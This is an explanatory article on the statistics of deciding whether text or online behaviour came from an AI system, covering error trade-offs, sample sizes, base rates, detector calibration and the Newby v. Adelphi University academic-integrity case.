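# Statistical power when attributing behaviour to AI systems from limited evidence

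## How a statistical test attributes an action to a machine

Attributing behaviour to an AI system means deciding, from the traces an action left, whether an AI system or a person was responsible for the action. The traces may be an essay, the posts of a social media account, a visitor's clicks in an online shop, a series of prices or the commands an intruder typed on a server. Language models write fluent prose, and AI agents (language models connected to tools that let them browse, post, buy and run commands) now do many things online that only people used to do, so it is rarely obvious from a trace who made it. Teachers, platforms, regulators and security staff still have to decide, often with very little evidence.

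Such decisions take the form of a statistical hypothesis test. An investigator measures a feature of the trace, compares it with what people usually produce, and concludes "AI" if the difference is large enough. A detector is a program that automates this by scoring each text, account or session and flagging those above a threshold. The test can wrongly flag human cases or miss AI ones, and an investigator can calculate, or at least bound, how often each error will occur before accusing anyone. Statistical power, the less familiar half of that calculation, is the share of genuine AI cases that the test catches. A test with low power attracts few complaints because the AI cases it misses pass for human.

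### The two errors and the trade between them

Every test has a null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless the evidence overturns it. In attribution, the usual null hypothesis is that a person produced the behaviour, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that an AI did. The false-positive rate is the share of human cases that the test wrongly attributes to AI. Power, which computer scientists call the true-positive rate, is the share of AI cases that the test correctly attributes to AI. Each rate is calculated within a group of known origin, so the false-positive rate would be the same whether AI produced half of all the cases or none of them.

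In 1933 the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out how the two errors constrain each other. They pictured every possible outcome as a point in a space, and a test as a region of that space. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the observed outcome falls inside the region. The false-positive rate is then the probability of landing in the region when the null hypothesis is true, and power is the probability of landing there when the alternative is true. Shrinking the region can make the false-positive rate as small as desired, but a smaller region also contains fewer of the outcomes that the alternative produces, so power falls. Neyman and Pearson recalled an old problem about courts, whether it is worse "to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty", and left the balance to the investigator because it can't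 be derived mathematically.

Lowering the false-positive rate without collecting more evidence can greatly reduce power. Suppose that a trait, such as a particular way of opening a post, appears in 50% of posts by people and 55% of posts by an AI system, and that an investigator has 616 independent posts from one source. On average, about 308 of them will show the trait if the source is human and about 339 if it is an AI, with a standard deviation of about 12 in either case. If the investigator flags any source with more than about 328, the false-positive rate is 5% and power is 80%. Raising the cut-off to 337 lowers the false-positive rate to 1% and power to 56%. To accuse only one human source in 10,000, the investigator must raise the cut-off to about 354, well above what an AI source usually produces, and power drops to 11%.

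A better choice of region can ease the trade-off between false positives and power, up to a point. The best region depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if AI was responsible than if a person was. Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a given false-positive rate, no test has more power than the one that flags the outcomes with the highest likelihood ratios. Each outcome added to the region raises both the false-positive rate and the power, and the likelihood ratio is the power gained per unit of false-positive rate. The best test therefore adds outcomes from the highest ratio down until it reaches the allowed false-positive rate. Replacing any of them with outcomes that have lower ratios would reduce the power at the same false-positive rate.

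Their examples show how a poor choice of test reduces power. In one, the task is to detect, from five measurements and with a 1% false-positive rate, that the spread of a population is twice what the null hypothesis assumes. The best test misses the change 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the fact that the mean is known, misses it 49% of the time. Much of the work on better detectors aims at gains of this sort.

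The proof requires both sets of probabilities to be fully known. In practice, the human side is usually a composite null hypothesis, which covers many possible human sources without specifying which one applies. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) argues that this is the case for students' essays. Commercial detectors avoid the requirement by learning from examples, with mixed success. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several of these detectors under a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate that a decision-maker would tolerate, fixed in advance. Under a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still detected AI text accurately.

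### How much evidence a test needs

More observations improve both error rates at once, because averages over many observations scatter less. A standard formula, set out in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of independent observations, n, that a test of proportions needs:

n ≥ [ (a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

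Here p₀ is the share of human observations with the trait and p₁ the share of AI observations with it. The numbers a and b come from the normal curve and express how strict the two error rates are: a is 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate and 3.719 for one in 10,000, and b is 0.842 for 80% power. With a trait at 50% and 55%, the answers are about 620 and about 2,080. Wider gaps need far less:

| Trait in AI observations (50% in human ones) | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 1 in 10,000 |
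|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 | about 1,000 | about 2,080 |
| 60% | about 150 | about 250 | about 520 |
| 75% | about 23 | about 38 | about 80 |

Reading across the table, cutting false accusations five-hundredfold, from 5% to one in 10,000, takes only about three and a half times as much evidence. Reading up the table, halving the gap between human and AI behaviour quadruples the number of observations needed. A log of 2,000 independent events is therefore enough for a strict test on a weak trait. A single page of text often isn't, and someone who has only that would do better to look for a trait that differs more between the two sources.

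### A ceiling on every detector

Nobody designing a detector needs to try every possible trait to learn how well the best one could do. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any one event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same outcome. Now take the event "the detector flags this case". Its probability under the AI distribution is the power, and under the human distribution it is the false-positive rate. The difference between the two cannot exceed the largest difference over all events, so

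power ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance.

Garland considers a university that wants no student to face a false-positive rate above 1%. If the nearest student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from the AI system's output, no detector that sees only the essay, however good, can catch more than 6% of AI-written submissions. The 0.05 is illustrative, since nobody has measured such distances for real students. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, expresses the same limit in terms of overlap. If human and AI sources are equally common, the lowest possible average error rate is (1 − distance)/2. At a distance of 0.05 that is 47.5%, only slightly better than the 50% from random guessing.

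Actual power may be lower than the ceiling. For a single post judged on the trait that appears in either 50% or 55% of posts, the distance is also 0.05, which allows up to 6% power at a 1% false-positive rate. The best available test reaches only 1.1%, because staying within that rate limits it to flagging one in fifty of the posts that show the trait, chosen at random.

Computer scientists have argued over what this ceiling means for detection. Sadasivan and colleagues used the inequality to argue that detection must get closer to guessing as models write more like people, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023). In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that this holds for a single sample, but that an investigator looking into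 a Twitter account can collect many posts. The relevant distance is then between whole collections, and it grows with the number of posts.

Their argument starts with an event that has probability q under the human source and q + δ under the AI source. Such an event exists if the two distributions are a distance δ apart. The test counts how often the event happens in n independent samples. The expected count is qn for the human source and (q + δ)n for the AI source, so the cut-off is placed halfway between them. For each source, the chance that the count falls on the wrong side of the cut-off is at most e^(−nδ²/2), which shrinks quickly once n is much larger than 1/δ². The distance between the two collections of n samples is therefore at least 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2). For δ = 0.05, that guarantees a distance of about 0.85 with 2,076 samples and more than 0.99 with 5,000. With enough samples, the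 test can distinguish any two sources that are not identical.

That answers the impossibility claim for accounts and server logs, but it does little to help the lecturer with one essay, who cannot draw 5,000 more from the same process. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results because they describe different amounts of evidence. He adds that a longer text never makes the best possible detector less accurate, but that steady improvement with length is guaranteed only if human and machine writing keep differing in the added text.

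Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and encyclopedia passages, using a simple classifier based only on which words occur. They measured the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. Giving the classifier two samples from a source instead of one raised that chance from 73% to 97%. If the scores followed bell curves, doubling the evidence would have raised it only to about 81%, so something else in the set-up probably helped, and the result is better evidence that a second sample helps than of how much it helps.

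The 1/δ² rule also describes an unfavourable case, in which AI systems and people both show a behaviour often, but at slightly different rates. If 5% of AI observations show a trait that no person ever shows, the distance is again 0.05, but 32 independent observations give 80% power with no false positives, because one sighting is enough. Investigators who can find or plant such a signal need far fewer observations to detect it, though they also have to establish that people never show it, which itself takes a good deal of evidence.

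### Observations that repeat each other

All these counts assume that observations are independent. Consecutive words in a sentence, posts in one thread or requests in one browsing session resemble each other, and an observation that could be predicted from earlier ones adds little information. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to grouped samples, such as sentences on one topic, where samples in the same group depend on each other. The required number of samples rises with group size and the strength of the dependence.

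*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) handles the same problem with a ratio, the number of independent observations equivalent to one real observation. In a simulation where each token (a word or piece of a word) has a correlation of 0.3 with the one before, the ratio is 0.54. A test with a 1% false-positive rate and 80% power then needs 298 tokens, compared with 161 if the tokens were independent. At the same ratio, the running example would need about 1,140 posts instead of 616.

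More observations can make up for dependence that fades with distance, as in that simulation, but not for dependence that never fades. If every pair of observations has a correlation of 0.1, a million of them estimate an average no more precisely than ten independent ones would. The posts of one account are a little like this, since they all carry the habits of whoever runs it. A thousand posts may establish beyond doubt that the account favours some phrase without showing whether an AI system or a person with that habit is writing.

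Measurements of real detectors roughly match the theory. Janga and Zhan ran three detectors on encyclopedia entries, news, product reviews and text from two small open models, setting the false-positive rate to 5% at each text length. The best detector, Binoculars, which compares how two language models predict the same passage, caught 10.5% of AI passages at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200. A detector that uses only the probability a language model gives to the words caught 36.3% at 200 tokens but only 3.7% at 10, less than the 5% of human passages it flagged. Janga and Zhan estimate that this detector would need around 1,100 tokens to reach 80% power.

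A threshold applied to texts of different lengths has no single false-positive rate. A Binoculars threshold set on 200-token passages wrongly flagged 29.4% of human passages at 10 tokens, because scores vary more on short passages. For the simpler detector, reusing the 200-token threshold gave a rate of 1.0%, because its scores for human text also fall as passages get shorter.

### From a flag to a probability

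Neyman and Pearson described their tests as rules of behaviour which ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". They added that such a rule does not show whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case, which is what matters to a person facing an accusation. Calculating the probability that AI produced a flagged text requires both the test's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of AI cases in the population before any test.

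Suppose a detector with 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate checks 10,000 texts. If the base rate of AI texts is 10%, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI texts and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged texts that are AI, is then 900 out of 990, or about 91%. If the base rate is only 1%, the detector flags 90 of the 100 AI texts and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, and the positive predictive value falls to about 48%.

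| Base rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | about 91% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | about 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | about 100 of 9,990 | about 8% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. The odds that AI wrote the text, given the evidence, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A flag from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so it turns odds of 1 to 9 into 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 into 90 to 99. The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied together, so two weak clues from unrelated sources can shift the odds more than one strong clue. A second detector run on the same text does not count as independent evidence, because whatever misled the first may well mislead the second.

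A flag also doesn't distinguish strong cases from marginal ones. In the example of the 616 posts, a flag at the 5% level has a likelihood ratio of 16 on average. But a count of 329, just over the threshold, is only about three times as probable from an AI source as from a human one. At 339, the typical count for an AI source, the ratio is about 23. When the count is known, its own likelihood ratio is a better measure of the evidence than the flag's average.

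Detectors often print a percentage instead, and readers take "98% AI" for the probability that AI wrote the text. Schnell points out that the number may be something else, such as a rescaled score, a rank within some reference collection or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made. Even if it is a probability, it depends on the base rate of AI texts in the collection that the developer used to set it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the correction for a change of base rate. If a score of 98% is accurate for a collection in which half the texts are AI, the corrected score is about 84% where 10% are AI and about 33% where 1% are. The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that the human and AI texts are of the same kind as before.

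Base rates are rarely known. An institution can estimate one by taking the share of its texts that a detector flags and correcting it for false positives and false negatives. Otherwise, it can calculate the result for several plausible base rates and check whether the decision changes.

### When to act on a flag

Even a correct probability does not say what to do. Elkan starts from the principle that one should choose the action with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that AI was responsible, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a miss, and suppose for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. Accusing costs (1 − p) × F on average, because it does harm only if the accused is innocent. Letting the matter go costs p × M. Accusing is the cheaper course when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

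p > F / (F + M).

The threshold for an accusation is 50% if a false accusation is as bad as a miss, 90% if it is nine times as bad, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad. With the detector from the last example and a base rate of 10%, a flag has a 91% chance of being correct, which is just above the 90% threshold but well below the 99% one. With a base rate of 1%, that chance falls below even the 50% threshold, so the same flag does not justify an accusation in any of the three cases.

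The same rule determines how strong the evidence must be. The likelihood ratio has to exceed F/M, the harm of a false accusation relative to that of a miss, multiplied by the prior odds that a human was responsible. If the base rate of machine cases is 1% and a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 × 99, or 891. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 falls short by a factor of about ten, so an independent clue with a likelihood ratio of ten would make up the difference.

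F depends on the action taken in response to a flag. Expelling an innocent student harms her far more than asking her to talk through her argument. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment which is most likely legitimate, because a refusal is a nuisance and a fraud is a heavy loss. A website can show a suspected bot an extra puzzle for the same reason. If wrongly troubling a person does a ninth as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 10%, and the 48% flag that could not support an accusation is more than enough. Legal standards of proof can also be read as thresholds of this kind, though courts rarely spell out the harms they are weighing.

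### How well anyone knows the false-positive rate

Everything above treats the false-positive rate as known, but in practice it has to be measured on a calibration set, a collection of cases whose origin is certain. A good detector may make no errors on that set even if its true rate is above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent human cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, so n cases without an error show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting no deaths in short series of operations to use this "rule of three".

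The research group Epoch AI recently tested three AI-text detectors, using each detector's own verdict at its default setting. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages that predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, or 3.8%. The rule of three puts the false-positive rates of Pangram and GPTZero below about 0.6%. On AI text written from simple prompts, each of the three detectors missed at most 0.7%.

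But the 495 passages came from 99 authors, about five each. If a detector tends to misjudge either all of an author's passages or none of them, the number of independent cases is closer to 99 and the limit closer to 3%. This difference matters when AI text is rare. If 1% of passages are AI-written, a flag would be correct about 62% of the time with a false-positive rate of 0.6%, but only about 25% of the time with a rate of 3%.

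Showing that a detector falsely accuses no more than one human in 10,000 takes about 30,000 human cases without an error. A detector whose true error rate is exactly one in 10,000 would pass that test only one time in twenty. To have an 80% chance of passing, its true rate must be about one in 134,000. If the detector makes one error, the same claim requires about 47,000 cases.

Such a strict threshold also requires a large collection of human texts. Janga and Zhan's method ranks a new text's score among the scores of the human texts in a calibration set. With m such texts, the smallest false-positive rate it can guarantee is one in m + 1, so a threshold of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 human texts. These also have to be the same kind of text as the one being checked. When Janga and Zhan set a single threshold for their three kinds of text together, the simpler detector's false-positive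 rate at 50 tokens was close to 5% overall, but 13.2% for encyclopedia passages and 0.8% for news stories.

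## One student essay: Newby v. Adelphi University

How often a detector wrongly flags writing as AI-generated depends on whose writing it scores, and a university rarely knows how the student who wrote a given essay normally writes. One such essay led to a case in a New York court. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University with a diagnosis of autism, submitted it for a history course on 7 November 2024. He had worked on it with a tutor from the university's support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI.

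### What the court decided

Judge Randy Sue Marber set out the sequence of events in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). On 20 November Oelze asked Newby whether he had written the essay with Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects grammar and can generate text. Oelze reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly but denied that AI had written the essay. According to Newsday, Newby says his help with grammar came from a tutor. Oelze filed a misconduct report the same day. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker with a built-in AI detector, had given the essay an AI score of 100%, and Oelze added that the essay lacked "the voice that I associate with Orion (or any college student)".

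Newby objected in writing. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. On 3 December Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected LaCombe's team to reach its own decision, but that the system seemed to hold a student responsible unless the student contested the claim again. Newby asked for an appeal. LaCombe refused, writing that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

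On 28 January 2026 Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. In her view Oelze's email undermined the accusation so badly that the finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason". LaCombe had "failed to even consider" the two contrary detector results. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser promised in its code of conduct, and it had made the right to appeal meaningless by leaving the appeal to the officer who made the original decision.

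A New York court reviewing discipline at a private university asks only whether the university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, so Marber did not decide who wrote the essay or how accurate detectors are. She held that LaCombe had to consider the two scores of 0%, not that they outweighed the one of 100%. She neither accepted nor rejected Adelphi's claim in its court papers that Turnitin was reliable and accurate. Oelze's email counted heavily in court, but it is weak evidence about authorship because it was about the procedure, not the essay. An officer who followed every rule would still have had to work out how likely it was that AI wrote the essay.

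### What a score of 100% means

According to Turnitin's guide, the detector scores each sentence in the context of the text around it, labels every sentence above a threshold as AI, and reports the labelled share. The guide describes the October 2026 version, which is two years newer than the one that scored Newby's essay. A score of 100% therefore means that every sentence was above the threshold, not that the essay was certainly written by AI. Because the surrounding text influences each score, forty labelled sentences are not forty independent findings. Turnitin warns that the result is mostly "all or nothing" in documents of only a few hundred words.

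Turnitin has itself confused two probabilities. In 2023 its chief product officer gave a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4% and explained it as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. A false-positive rate is the chance that a human-written sentence is highlighted, and the two can differ widely. Suppose the detector highlights 1,000 sentences in a collection with 9,000 human-written ones, and 40 of the 1,000 are human-written. Then 4% of the highlighted sentences are human-written, but the false-positive rate is 40 out of 9,000, or about 0.4%.

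Turnitin states a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents, counting any score above 20% as a flag. False flags can therefore make up at most 1% of all essays, which limits the share of high scores that can be wrong even if the detector's power is unknown. Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15% of essays since October 2025 scored above 80%, up from 3% in April 2023. At most about one in 15 of the recent high scores is therefore false, compared with up to a third in April 2023. At US institutions, 19.4% of essays score above 80%, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), so at most about 5% of those scores are false. As more students used AI, the same score became better evidence without any improvement in the detector.

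If Turnitin's own error rate is right, that calculation is reassuring about the average student with a high score. It is less informative about Newby, because he needs the error rate for students who write as he does, with his disabilities and a tutor's help. Neither side appears to have given the court that rate. The table shows the probability that AI wrote a flagged essay for several possible error rates, assuming a detector with 80% power.

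| Base rate of AI essays | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 25% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 64% | 31% |
| 20% | 95% | 80% | 50% |

Adelphi's code requires a preponderance of the evidence, which usually means that the accusation is more likely true than not. Whether a flag alone meets that standard depends on two numbers that LaCombe did not have.

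### Three detectors and one essay

The two scores of 0% should count in Newby's favour, but it is hard to say how much. In the middle cell of the table, a flag leaves a 64% probability of AI authorship. If the other two detectors also have 80% power and 5% false positives, and their errors are independent, the two clean results reduce that probability to 7%. If the second of them always gives the same answer as the first, the probability is 27%. If their errors are independent but each catches only a fifth of AI essays, the probability is still 56%.

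Real detectors make overlapping errors. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL English test. Schnell recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and that all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most. Agreement among the seven was therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent flags would have been.

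More recent detectors also make correlated errors, though to a lesser degree. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained 23 detectors, each on text from a different model version, and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. In total, 11.9% of the human-written abstracts were flagged by at least one detector. That figure would have been about 21% if the detectors' errors were independent and 1% if they were identical.

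Anyone who keeps trying detectors until one flags an essay will therefore accuse far more people than any single detector's error rate implies. Likewise, a family that keeps trying detectors until one clears the essay is more likely to get a wrong result than any single error rate implies. There is no sign that either side did this in Newby's case, but a university can prevent it by choosing its detectors beforehand and measuring their combined error rate. When Nakajima and Mizuno calibrated their 23 detectors together, false flags fell to around 1%, and the set still caught 99.3% of rewrites from the median model version.

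Oelze's remark about voice is not independent of the Turnitin score either. Whatever led the detector to score the prose as machine-written, perhaps a tutor's corrections, may also have made it sound wrong to the professor.

### When the writer's habits are unknown

Garland starts from the gap in LaCombe's evidence, which is that an assessor with only one essay does not know how its author usually writes. The null hypothesis is composite because each student's writing has its own distribution, so a detector with a low average false-positive rate may still have a high one for some students.

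Garland derives two limits from the rule that power cannot exceed the false-positive rate by more than the total variation distance. Consider a student whose writing lies within a distance δ of the AI system's output. Rearranging the rule shows that this student's false-positive rate is at least the power minus δ. Now suppose that a share s of all students are that close. Even if the detector never flags an essay by anyone else,

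average false-positive rate ≥ s × (power − δ).

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of the AI system and the detector has 80% power. The average false-positive rate is then at least 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5%. If 10,000 students each submit one essay they wrote themselves, the university can expect about 750 false accusations.

Garland's other limit, the 6% ceiling on power, follows from the same rule. A cap on each student's false-positive rate must hold even for the student whose writing is closest to the AI system's. Power therefore cannot exceed the 1% cap plus the 5% distance between that student's writing and the AI system's.

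Both proofs are sound, but Garland's inputs are illustrative and unmeasured. To argue that they are plausible, he cites the TOEFL results and the 20–33% share of international students in enrolments at diverse universities. He also cites an estimate that pooled human writing lay at a distance of 0.2 to 0.4 from the output of GPT-3 models, and infers that some individual students could be within 0.1. That doesn't follow because, as his own appendix shows, the pooled distance can't exceed the average distance of individual students, and it may be much smaller. A hundred students whose writing differs from the AI system's in different ways could, when pooled, resemble it closely.

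Measured error rates offer a better check. Rearranging the first inequality shows that the share of writers close to the AI system can be no larger than the average false-positive rate divided by (power − δ). Nakajima and Mizuno ran the commercial detector Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. With 95% confidence, the false-positive rate is below 0.11%. Pangram also caught 93.5% of abstracts that GPT-5 had rewritten. At most about one in 800 of the human-written abstracts can therefore have come from someone within 0.05 of GPT-5's rewrites, which is far below 10%. First-year students may write differently from scientists publishing in PNAS, but the result shows that a large overlap can't be assumed.

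The same calculation shows why a low average false-positive rate may not protect someone like Newby. Suppose Turnitin has 80% power and an average false-positive rate of exactly 1%. Up to 1.3% of students could then be within 0.05 of the AI system, and the detector would flag at least three-quarters of what they wrote. At a university of 10,000, up to about 130 students could face repeated accusations even though the published error rate is correct. Garland's argument allows for such a group but does not show that it exists.

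The assignment also matters. Garland expects more overlap in a 500-word summary of a set article, which can be written well in only a few ways, than in an essay on personal experience. Length matters too, because his formulas use the distance between whole essays. Even if a student's individual sentences could pass for a model's, forty of them together may differ clearly from the model's writing.

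Garland recommends that before using a detector, universities test it on essays known to be human-written from each group of students, to find out which students are at risk of being wrongly flagged. By the rule of three, a university would need about 300 such essays from a group, with none flagged, to show that the group's false positive rate is below 1%. Collecting that many is feasible for second-language students but much harder for a small group such as autistic first-years.

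### Why measured error rates run from 0% to 100%

Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate by testing it on student and scholarly writing from before ChatGPT, since any flag on that writing is almost certainly false. These tests have produced rates from 0% to 100%, largely because they used different detectors at different settings. Some critics doubt that the rate can be measured at all. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* quotes Bassett and colleagues (2026), who object that false positives look exactly like genuine cases. That objection applies to a single essay written today, but not to the older writing used in these tests.

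In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors on 135,389 manuscripts that non-native English speakers had submitted to a professional editing service, and on the edited versions. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of the original manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, and log-rank, which checks how highly a language model ranks each word the writer chose, flagged 100%.

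Park and colleagues used every detector at its standard settings. A detector that flags every human manuscript at those settings might still separate human from AI text at a threshold better suited to the material. A false positive rate of 0% can also mislead, because a detector that never flags anything would have the same rate. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two other open detectors on AI-rewritten abstracts. At a 1% false positive rate, each detector missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model version.

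The editing also changed the results. After a human editor corrected the English, the share of manuscripts flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while the share flagged by another detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Help from another person can evidently raise or lower a score, although an editor's corrections are not the same as a tutor's advice.

The high rates in the TOEFL study had a similar cause. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language often stick to familiar words and constructions, so their prose is easier to predict. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share of flagged essays fell from 61.3% to 11.6%. Schnell contrasts this with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for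 essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. A detector calibrated for one kind of essay can avoid errors that a general one makes.

Current commercial detectors rarely flag old human writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports the same result for 200 human texts of various kinds, and HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a test on 160 genuine student assignments that also produced no false positives. These samples are so small that, on their own, they show only that the false positive rates are below about 1%, 1.5% and 1.9% respectively. *AI-written admissions essays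 are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found low rates for both detectors on applicants' essays from before ChatGPT. Turnitin's own test is by far the largest, as the company runs each new version of its detector on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. That sample is large enough to establish the average rate, but it can't show that every group of writers has the same rate.

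For recent texts the figures are much higher and harder to interpret. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry but 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the detectors are biased against some kinds of prose, because texts with long and academic words tend to score higher. But Pangram flagged none of their 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and it should have flagged some if theological prose as such triggered it. This suggests that either theologians have changed how they write or many of them now use AI.

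The spread also comes partly from what counts as AI writing. Karr and colleagues had the model Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of human abstracts. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags were correct in that a model had worked on the wording, but if a university allows students to polish their prose with AI, flags like these would fall on students who broke no rule. The dispute over Grammarly at Adelphi raises the same difficulty. Turnitin reports that its detector usually does not flag Grammarly's grammar corrections but will probably flag text from Grammarly's generative features. So even if Newby did use Grammarly, that would not show whether he broke a rule.

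Texts that mix human and AI writing are also the ones detectors most often get wrong. Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah (2026) tested Turnitin and Originality on 192 human, AI and mixed texts, including essays by students of English as a foreign language. Turnitin correctly classified 61% of the texts as human, AI or mixed, and Originality 69%. Turnitin recognised 31% of the mixed texts and Originality 2%. The 61% and 69% figures reflect every kind of mistake, so they can't be compared with a false-positive rate.

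Power varies even more than the false-positive rate, because it depends on the model that wrote the text. Pangram missed 6.5% of abstracts rewritten by GPT-5, but 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Students can also run AI text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to avoid detection. When Karr and colleagues did this to the AI abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of them. A score of 0% is therefore weak evidence of innocence unless the detector is known to catch text from the model in question. The judgment contains no such evidence about the two detectors that cleared Newby.

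Turnitin tells its critics that it accepts missing some AI text in order to avoid false accusations. It displays no score below 20%, and it included second-language learners in its training data. When a 2026 study found its scores inconsistent, the company replied that the test had used a small set of artificially mixed documents (Luckhurst, *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'*). It also tells universities not to act on the score alone. Recent evidence mostly supports the company's claim of a low average false-positive rate for wholly human writing. Its advice against relying on the score alone is just as well founded, and Adelphi would have done better to follow it.

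### Evidence from outside the prose

A Dubai court considered the same complaint about detectors in a case with better evidence. A master's student in law who was dismissed over his thesis argued that detection software could not prove misconduct. The Court of Cassation rejected his final appeal on 29 October 2026 (Ali, *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct*, 2026). A court-appointed expert had checked the thesis against the legal record and found inaccurate references and judicial rulings that did not exist. The court held that doubts about detectors did not affect those findings.

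Citing a ruling that does not exist is strong evidence of AI writing because language models invent sources fairly often and people seldom do. This evidence is also nearly independent of a detector's score, since the expert finds it by looking up the ruling rather than judging the style. Inaccurate references to real sources are weaker evidence because people often make such mistakes. The Dubai court did not have to decide who wrote the thesis, since submitting invented rulings is misconduct regardless of who invented them.

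An ordinary history essay may contain nothing so revealing, but a university can get new evidence by questioning the student, as Schnell recommends. An examiner can ask why the essay uses a particular example, or change an assumption and see whether the student can follow the argument through. The examiner can also base each question on the previous answer, which a detector can't do with a finished text.

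The next table starts from a 64% probability of AI authorship after a flag and shows how such evidence could change it. All the percentages for students are illustrative.

| Further evidence | Chance if AI wrote the essay | Chance if the student did | Likelihood ratio | New probability of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student explains the essay well | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 37% |
| Student explains it badly | 70% | 10% | 7 | 93% |
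| Student explains it badly, but finds interviews hard | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 76% |
| Full history of drafts | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 16% |
| No drafts, though the course required them | 90% | 5% | 18 | 97% |
| No drafts, and no rule about keeping them | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 76% |
| Essay cites a source that does not exist | 20% | 0.2% | 100 | 99% |

An oral defence has Garland's problem too, because honest students differ in how well they speak as well as in how they write. Newby has language and auditory processing disorders, according to his mother. If students like him often struggle to explain their own work, a poor interview is much weaker evidence against him than it would be against another student, and an examiner who ignored this would repeat the detector's mistake. Giving such a student the questions in writing, with time to answer, would make the result more informative.

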